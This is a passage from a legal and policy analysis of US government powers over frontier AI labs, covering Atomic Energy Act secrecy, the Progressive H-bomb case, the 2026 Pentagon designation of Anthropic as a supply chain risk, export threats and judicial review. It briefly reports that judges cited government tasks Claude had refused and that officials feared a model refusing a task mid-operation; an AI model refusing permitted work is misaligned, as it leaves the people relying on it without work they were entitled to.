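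Private funding did not free KMS Fusion from government control. The company tried to get patents and needed the approval of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue. In an interview for the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled going to AEC headquarters to tell its Director of Classification what he and his colleagues were seeing. Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Department of Energy, which took over the AEC's weapons work, told the Federation of American Scientists he recalled officials treating some of the company's technology as classified.

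The AEC did not stop KMS Fusion completely. In May 1974 the company announced that its lasers had probably produced neutrons from fusion (*KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion*, Physics Today, 1974). By 1976 it was working under a government contract (*The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc*, GAO, 1978). A frontier lab under a similar law might likewise continue its research but need the government's permission and, later, its funding.

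The AEC also tried to find private work before anyone published it. In 1972 it told "any person" who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to notify it, so that it could advise on classification. In June 2001 the Energy Secretary ruled that some privately produced information about SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium, was Restricted Data. SILEX came from an Australian company, and the United States and Australia had signed a cooperation agreement on it in 1999. American officials could not have controlled the work in Australia through the Atomic Energy Act alone.

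### The hydrogen bomb article

Most private parties gave in when officials objected. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. The government has taken only one private party to court for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret, according to Quist.

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. The article was called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Officials said that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

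In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily stopped publication on March 9 and issued a longer injunction on March 26. This was a prior restraint, an order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and said there is a heavy presumption that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

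Warren distinguished Morland's article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical. The government had not shown that publishing the Papers would cause more than embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited their publication. Morland's article described how a working weapon operated, and the Atomic Energy Act expressly prohibited disclosing that information. Warren compared publishing the article to revealing troop movements in wartime. The Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government could prevent such disclosures.

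The magazine argued that anyone could find the information in public sources. Warren found that some of the central concepts were not public and that Morland had needed skill to select and combine the rest. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since making a hydrogen bomb required advanced industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but that wrongly allowing it would be an irreversible error that might contribute to a nuclear war.

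The magazine appealed, and an appeals court heard the case on September 13. Three days later, a small newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much of the same information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so his decision does not bind other judges. But the government had kept the article out of print for about six months, which is as long as the hypothetical lab's lead.

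### What the Atomic Energy Act covers in AI today

Some of what an AI model writes could already be Restricted Data. The definition refers to "all data" on certain subjects and does not require a human author. If a model worked out an important and still-secret detail of a nuclear weapon design, its answer could fall within the definition, even if the model had learned only from public documents. The employee who prompted the model might then be barred from showing the answer to a colleague who lacked a clearance.

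A 1998 regulation limits this somewhat by requiring the Energy Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, in writing, before officials can treat privately generated information as Restricted Data. A lab that did not know its model had produced a correct weapon design would also have a good defense to a criminal charge, because the government would have to prove that the lab had reason to expect harm. That defense would be weaker if federal experts had warned the lab about the model and the lab had kept it online.

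It is less clear whether the weights could be Restricted Data. If a model reliably gave secret design details, the government could argue that the weights contain those details, so sharing a copy would disclose them. The lab would answer that the weights are a general tool for producing text, and that almost everything in them concerns other subjects. Even if the government won, the lab might be able to remove the dangerous knowledge and release the rest of the model.

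Two members of the House have proposed the ATOMIC Act, which would have the Department of Energy test whether advanced models can generate sensitive nuclear information, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The bill would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and it includes protections for their trade secrets.

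The Atomic Energy Act does not cover the lab's methods for training models or automating research, because they are not about weapons, nuclear material or nuclear power. Officials could restrict a version of the model built to design warheads, but the lab could still use the same training techniques to build a model that writes software. Congress would need to pass a new law to make those techniques secret.

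### What an AI secrecy law would have to define

An AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would have to answer the same questions that Congress answered for nuclear energy.

| Question | Atomic Energy Act | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which knowledge is secret? | Data on nuclear weapons, nuclear material and its use for energy | The methods behind a dangerous model also have many harmless uses. |
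| When does the secrecy begin? | As soon as someone produces the data | Researchers may not know how powerful a method is until they test it on a large model. |
| Who may have access? | People with clearances who need the information for their work | Labs employ foreign nationals and rent computers from other companies. |
| Must inventors tell the government? | Yes, generally within 180 days | A six-month lead could be over by then. |
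| When can officials release the data? | When publication poses no "undue risk" | Researchers abroad may publish the same method first. |

Defining the restricted information would be the hardest part. A law that covered all information about automating AI research would include techniques that thousands of programmers use every day. McMahon's atomic energy bill had a similar problem, and Congress solved it by restricting nearly the whole field. That was feasible in 1946, when the government had produced most of the knowledge and employed many of the people who had it.

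Congress could instead cover only methods for training models above a certain size. Suppose it chose 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Three successive improvements that each halved the computing needed to train a given model would bring a model at that threshold down to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The methods most worth keeping secret could therefore bring a dangerous model below the threshold, where the law would not apply.

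A definition based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but researchers often can't tell what a new idea will enable a model to do until they build and test one. If the idea were secret from the start, they could break the law by discussing it before anyone knew it was dangerous. Congress could reduce this risk by making a method secret only after a senior official identified it in writing, as with SILEX. Such a law would work like a secrecy order that didn't require a patent application. It would give researchers fair warning, but officials would have to learn about the method before it spread.

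### Fissile material and computing power

Nuclear secrecy works partly because knowledge alone does not produce a bomb. A country that obtains a weapon design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and have few civilian uses. The US government owned all such material in the country for years, and it still licenses the people who hold it.

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to fissile material. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and officials could require a license for data centers above a certain size. But the same chips run ordinary business software and scientific research, and private companies around the world already own them. Better methods can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb.

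The difference is even greater once a lab has finished training. Someone who steals a bomb design must still build the bomb, but someone who steals weights can run the model on far fewer chips than the lab used to train it. Secrecy may therefore matter more for weights than for weapon designs, and controlling the hardware provides less protection if the weights leak.

### A few wartime laboratories and a worldwide field

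The history of fission offers some evidence that secrecy can protect a lead. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, before the government required it. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Quist explains that German scientists made an error in their own graphite measurements and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantities. Publishing the American paper might have corrected their mistake.

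Nuclear physicists struggled to agree on secrecy even though their community was small. Leo Szilard first asked colleagues to withhold their results in February 1939, but the effort failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group. AI research involves many more people, in universities and companies around the world, including in China. An American law would not bind most of them, and a foreign team could independently discover and publish a method that an American lab was required to keep secret.

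The comparison with nuclear research works better for a law limited to unpublished methods at a few frontier labs. Those labs already restrict access to their best techniques, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence on its research speed. Such a law could add clearances, security inspections and criminal penalties to these restrictions. It could delay competitors who needed those details, even if it could not stop them from finding other methods.

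Secrecy can also slow down the lab it protects. People working on the Manhattan Project were given only the information they needed for their jobs. Quist reports that this caused a significant delay in at least one case and may have contributed to a near-accident with uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. If an AI lab similarly divided knowledge of its automated research to limit leaks, fewer people could notice that a model was behaving dangerously.

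### Would an AI secrecy law survive the First Amendment?

The government would have the advantage of a specific statute, as it did in the *Progressive* case. Warren considered this the most important difference between that case and the Pentagon Papers case. But Congress cannot make a prior restraint constitutional just by authorizing it, so a court would still ask how serious and immediate the harm would be.

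Warren accepted that an article could do irreparable harm by helping another country get the hydrogen bomb sooner, even if that country would eventually have succeeded anyway. Government lawyers could make the same argument about a paper that let a Chinese lab close a six-month gap. But the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, while the danger from a faster training method depends on what developers build with it and how they use the result. A judge might well find that danger too uncertain.

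The public would also have a stronger reason to see AI research than it had to see hydrogen bomb designs. Warren thought readers could debate nuclear policy without knowing how a hydrogen bomb worked, but outside researchers need some technical details to check a lab's claims that its models are safe. A law that kept those details secret could prevent them from discovering a serious problem, so a court would probably look for an exception that let them report dangers.

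The hypothetical lab might not object to a ban on publication, because it wants to keep its methods secret anyway. A challenge would more likely come from an employee who wanted to warn the public, or from a university researcher who had discovered the same method independently. The government would have a better case against the employee if she had agreed to keep government secrets in return for access to them. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who published a book without the agency's approval. The university researcher would have made no such promise, so her case would be much closer to Morland's.

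### Who has proposed treating AI like nuclear technology?

Officials and politicians often compared AI to nuclear technology in 2026, but the most prominent bills would regulate AI systems without making research secret. On June 30, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. He was defending the administration's controls on powerful models and did not propose a new version of the Atomic Energy Act.

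The bill closest in severity to nuclear law came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy humanity. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

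Other proposals borrow from nuclear safety regulation. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI based partly on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The government would publish the levels, and independent examiners would check whether companies had the required safeguards. The bipartisan Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, but only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

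Support for tighter lab security is more common than support for secrecy by statute. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat lab security as a national security responsibility and not leave it to the companies. Leicht accepts that frontier AI poses security risks and expects the government to tighten control over information about the technology. But he warns that this could concentrate power in intelligence agencies or among political appointees, and wants security measures that distribute some of that power.

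*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes giving both the government and the public more information about automated AI research. This is also the research that a secrecy law would be most likely to cover. Congress could require labs to report the details to officials in confidence and publish only general measures of progress. But if it made all data on the subject secret, as it did with nuclear weapons, a lab might need permission even to tell the public how much of its research was done by AI.

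## What have officials obtained by threatening to use these powers?

Officials can use a law as leverage without issuing an order under it, as Baker pointed out about the Defense Production Act in 2021. A company that expects a compulsory order may prefer to negotiate, which lets officials avoid a court test of their authority. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic refused to comply, and the Pentagon excluded it from defense work without using the act.

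### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

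In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

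Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

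Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's computing power, are both major Pentagon contractors. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have cut Anthropic off from the computing power it needs to operate.

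Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026.

### Why Hegseth dropped the Defense Production Act

It was unclear whether officials could use the act to remove contractual restrictions, and a loss in court would have weakened the same threat against every other lab.

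The Pentagon also had little to gain from such an order. Claude was already running on its systems, so officials did not need the act to get it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. The day after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work. The designation punished Anthropic and warned its competitors without tying the military to an unwilling supplier, as an order would have.

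OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as well as high-stakes automated decisions. But according to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the published language may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because the restrictions depend on laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. If they are right, the Pentagon got from OpenAI most of what Anthropic had refused. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much Anthropic's treatment influenced OpenAI's terms.

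### What a supply chain designation does

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude risky technology suppliers from government work. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates to 2010, when Congress feared that hostile actors could sabotage Pentagon systems through a global supply chain. It covers only sensitive systems used for national security. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth claimed the matter was too urgent to wait.

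Neither law lets the government take a company's property or tell it what to build. Officials can refuse to buy from the company and can stop contractors from using its products in covered government work. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings went much further, and government lawyers later conceded that it had no statutory basis.

Before 2026, officials had publicly used these laws only once. In September 2025 the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of no earlier designation of an American company.

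### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. It sued over the first in federal district court in San Francisco and took the second directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews orders under the 2018 law.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the system |
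| First ruling | The district court suspended the designation on March 26. | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it on April 8. |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that section 3252 concerns covert attacks and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She found little evidence for the designation. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic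 might disable Claude or alter it during a military operation. Government lawyers later dropped that claim because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. They argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do the same and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

Lin also ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by not giving it a chance to respond first. But she rejected a claim that relied on the steel seizure case, because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority when he told agencies to stop using its products. Trump was deciding what the government buys, which is part of managing the executive branch, whereas Truman took over private mills. Lin left the Pentagon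 free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit majority applied a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a system without malice, so the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. The judges also cited government tasks that Claude had refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They excused the lack of notice because the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

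Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both courts can be right about the statutes, since the wording differs, but their First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed, not because of anything Anthropic said. The ultimatum supports this finding, since he threatened the designation over a contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused. However, Amodei had already warned about both uses in a January essay and a February newspaper interview. In his memo, Michael also attributed part of the risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", so it is difficult to believe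 that the company's speech played no part.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that applies to every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on November 18.

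Requests for rehearing by the full court usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improved Anthropic's chances. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. If the ruling stands, officials could apply it to suppliers outside AI, such as a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

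### Can a company be both essential and a risk?

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national defense, while a designation meant treating it as unsafe for the Pentagon to use. Lin took the contradiction as evidence that officials did not believe their own explanation.

The government can reasonably answer that a supplier can be dangerous because the military depends on it. A model that refuses a task during an operation does more harm if no substitute is ready. Endrias and Rozenshtein accepted that the Pentagon had a real concern about reliability but thought the law did not cover it.

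That answer does not explain what officials did next. They kept Claude in military systems for a transition of up to six months, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, accepting the "any lawful use" clause would not have removed the risk, and it is hard to see why Hegseth offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed.

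Agencies also wanted Anthropic's newer work. In April the company announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for cyber defense, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Journalists reported around then that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

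He had not softened his position by November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. He told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. That description is broader than the two restrictions in the court record. The shares were trading about 10% below their first-day close that morning, but his remarks may not have been the cause, since the shares had already fallen from $111.50 to $97.17 on the first day.

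### Nvidia's chief executive and a warning about exports

In November 2026 Pentagon leaders reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act to influence who ran Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal, and Trump wanted him back. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* relays a Washington Post report that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, wondered whether they could use the act to pressure the board. The Pentagon denied the report.

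The act does not let a president appoint a chief executive. One person familiar with the discussions described an indirect method, in which officials would make Nvidia shift more production to military projects. The company would have fewer chips to sell to commercial customers, which could hurt its profits and share price. But a court would have good reason to block such orders if the military need was only an excuse.

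Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. This was the closest officials came in 2026 to deciding who ran a major AI company, though they wanted to bring an executive back rather than remove one. The reinstatement is weak evidence that the act works as a threat, because Trump had publicly demanded Huang's return and called in to a board meeting to press for it, and directors may have wanted their founder back anyway. The act could have influenced the directors only if they knew what Hegseth and Feinberg were discussing.

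Michael made a more open threat in an October interview, vowing to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Labs had reason to take this seriously, since a single export letter had led Anthropic to take two models offline in June.

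A public threat can also damage the government's case later. If a lab refused an unrelated request and Commerce then sent it an export letter, the lab could quote Michael to argue that the security concern was a pretext. Hegseth's and Trump's posts helped Anthropic make this kind of argument in California. The argument might be less useful against an export order, because the 2018 export law limits judicial review.

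### Voluntary promises and government shares

The administration also relied on agreement. On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord with Trump. The six companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. These promises would not give officials a lab's weights, put the Pentagon's work first or stop a training run.

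The government can also gain influence by owning part of a company. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but mostly not yet paid. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. That year it also received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. The companies accepted this because Japan's Nippon Steel wanted to buy U.S. Steel and the president could block foreign takeovers. He would not have that leverage over an American lab without a foreign buyer.

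In June 2026 Trump talked about a partnership with AI companies, and Buntz described the government as a possible shareholder in them. The legal basis for such stakes is disputed. Critics of the Intel deal argued that Congress had authorized money for building chip factories, not for buying shares. The Government Corporation Control Act also requires specific legal authority before an agency acquires a corporation to act as its agent. That rule may not cover a minority stake that leaves the managers in charge, but taking control of a lab would be much closer to what it prohibits.

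Price is another obstacle. A 10% stake in Anthropic at its November valuation would cost almost $200 billion, more than 20 times the Intel deal. The government does not owe frontier labs comparable grants that it could exchange for shares, so officials would need money from Congress or something else to offer. If they offered to lift an export restriction, the lab could argue that officials were selling a license. A 10% stake also would not let officials dismiss a chief executive on their own or order a company to retrain a model.

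### When threats worked

A threat is more effective when a company loses money quickly and cannot get help from a court in time. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, and the company's Pentagon agreement was small compared with its other business. The June export order cut off customers worldwide, and no court intervened during the 18 days it lasted. Anthropic then promised officials earlier access to future models.

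The two demands also differed greatly. Amodei believed that dropping the last two restrictions would betray the purpose for which he had helped found the company. Early access for testing was a much smaller concession, and Anthropic had already briefed officials on Mythos before letting outsiders use it. The June result therefore shows that Anthropic would make a modest concession under heavy pressure, but not that the same pressure would have made it accept autonomous weapons.

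Officials have more leverage over a company when its competitors will do what it refuses to do. In April 1962 U.S. Steel raised its prices by $6 a ton, and several other producers followed. President Kennedy's officials opened an antitrust investigation and moved defense orders to competitors that had declined to raise prices. U.S. Steel reversed the increase within three days. In 2026 the Pentagon could similarly turn to OpenAI, which made its threat to exclude Anthropic believable but also meant that Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of frontier AI.

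The known cases probably understate how often threats succeed, because a company that gives in privately has little reason to announce it. Other labs could also have softened their terms after seeing what happened to Anthropic, without any official threatening them.

Officials would find it harder to threaten the hypothetical lab with exclusion. No competitor could supply an equal model, so the Pentagon would hurt itself by refusing to buy from the lab, and the lab would lose no sales of the model because it does not sell it. Officials would have more reason to threaten to use the Defense Production Act, but that threat would be less convincing because the act provides weak support for taking an unreleased model.

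## What could block an order, and how quickly?

An unlawful order can still achieve its purpose if nobody stops it in time. A federal judge can suspend an order within hours, while Congress usually needs weeks or months to act. How much a judge can help a frontier lab depends on what the order demands. A judge can lift a halt on the lab's work, but may be unable to retrieve every copy of a model that the lab has already handed over.

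### The first week

Suppose a lab receives an order on a Friday evening to stop its training run and deliver its unreleased weights by Monday. It could stop the run under protest, since engineers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the latest one. It could also refuse to deliver the weights until a judge heard its objections, though it would risk penalties if it lost.

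The lab's lawyers would ask a federal district judge for a temporary restraining order, which the judge can issue over a weekend and, in extreme cases, without hearing from the government. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14 with good cause. The lab would then seek a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case is decided. A judge can deny either request, and one refused the steel companies a restraining order the day after Truman seized their mills.

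The Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), and judges apply much the same test to restraining orders. The lab must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. When the government is the defendant, the last two requirements largely merge.

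Harm is irreparable if a later payment can't make up for it. Losing exclusive control of secret weights is a strong example, but the government would reply that the Fifth Amendment guarantees compensation for a taking. That argument is strongest when a statute authorizes the taking, and it failed in the steel case, where no statute did.

Lost sales are usually reparable, so a lab ordered only to halt would need another argument, such as that the losses threatened its survival, or that it could never recover them because the federal government is generally immune from damages claims over unlawful orders. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June 2026 export order, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability, according to Rasser.

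An injunction against the order may not last, because the government can appeal immediately and ask a higher court to suspend it. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let Trump administration policies take effect while appeals continued.

### National security claims and secret evidence

*Winter* also shows how much weight judges give to military claims. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because the sonar could harm whales. The Supreme Court removed the limits the Navy challenged, relying on senior officers' statements that they would make training less realistic. It held that the Navy's needs outweighed even a likely injury to the whales.

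This deference mostly concerns facts and predictions, such as whether a foreign army could use a model to attack power grids. Courts defer much less on what a law means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and may not defer to an agency just because the wording is ambiguous. A lab would therefore do better to argue that weights are not "articles" than to argue that its model is safe.

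Judges still expect some evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon designated Xiaomi, an electronics maker, as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI and an award that a Chinese ministry had given its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this inadequate and blocked the designation 57 days after the Pentagon announced it. He doubted that serious security interests were at stake, partly because the Pentagon had not used the power for almost two decades. A lab could make the same argument about an old seizure law that had gone unused, though officials could answer that no earlier technology had made using it necessary.

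The government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the lab. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. The ruling came almost 22 months after the president's order.

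Secret evidence would handicap a lab less in a dispute about its own model, which its engineers probably understand better than officials do. The lab would have more trouble answering a classified report that foreign spies were about to steal the weights. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case entirely, which can prevent a court from deciding some claims.

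### Where Congress has limited review

People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a judge set aside an agency's action if it is illegal, arbitrary or taken without the required procedure. Congress exempted export controls from most of the APA but gave the Defense Production Act a much narrower exemption.

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the 2018 export control law from the APA's rules on public comment and from sections 701 to 706, which provide for judicial review. Its two exceptions preserve hearing rights in certain penalty cases. A lab could therefore get a formal hearing before paying a civil penalty for violating an export order, but it would have no equivalent right to challenge the order itself if it obeyed.

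The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, recommended in 1991 that Congress repeal an earlier version of this exemption. It acknowledged that exports were a sensitive area but thought judicial review under the APA was generally appropriate. Congress still included an exemption in the 2018 law.

The Defense Production Act exempts only regulations, and only from the Administrative Procedure Act's procedural requirements (50 U.S.C. 4559; 5 U.S.C. 551 to 559). It does not exempt orders from the judicial review provisions in 5 U.S.C. 701 to 706. Until October 1992 the exemption covered all functions under the Defense Production Act, so a lab could argue that Congress deliberately narrowed it. The Defense Production Act also has its own requirement of at least 30 days for public comment on regulations, which officials can initially waive for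 urgent temporary rules.

A lab could ask a judge to set aside a Commerce Department rated order as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). It could not use the APA against an order from the president, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under that law. The lab could still sue the official who carried out the order, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown* (1952). But judges will rarely review a finding that a statute leaves to the president's discretion, such as whether a plant can be "readily converted".

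Even under the export law, the lab could still bring some claims. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear to bar constitutional claims, so the lab could argue that officials were punishing its speech or had denied it due process. It could also argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion made a version of that argument in its complaint, which Rasser quoted, claiming that the June order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest".

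In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that when no statute provides for review, a claim that an agency exceeded its powers generally requires the agency to have violated a specific prohibition. The Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass". A lab might convince a judge that online use of a model is not an export and still lose, because misreading a definition may not be a serious enough error. The June order's broad theory of exports, though its weakest part, could therefore be surprisingly hard to challenge.

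Secrecy and timing can also prevent review. The government does not publish is-informed letters, according to Just Security, so customers may not know what to challenge. Harvard Law Review noted that Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. Officials can also withdraw an order before a judge rules. The case may continue unless they show that they won't do the same thing again, but the order will have ended before the company gets a ruling.

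### Court time and AI progress

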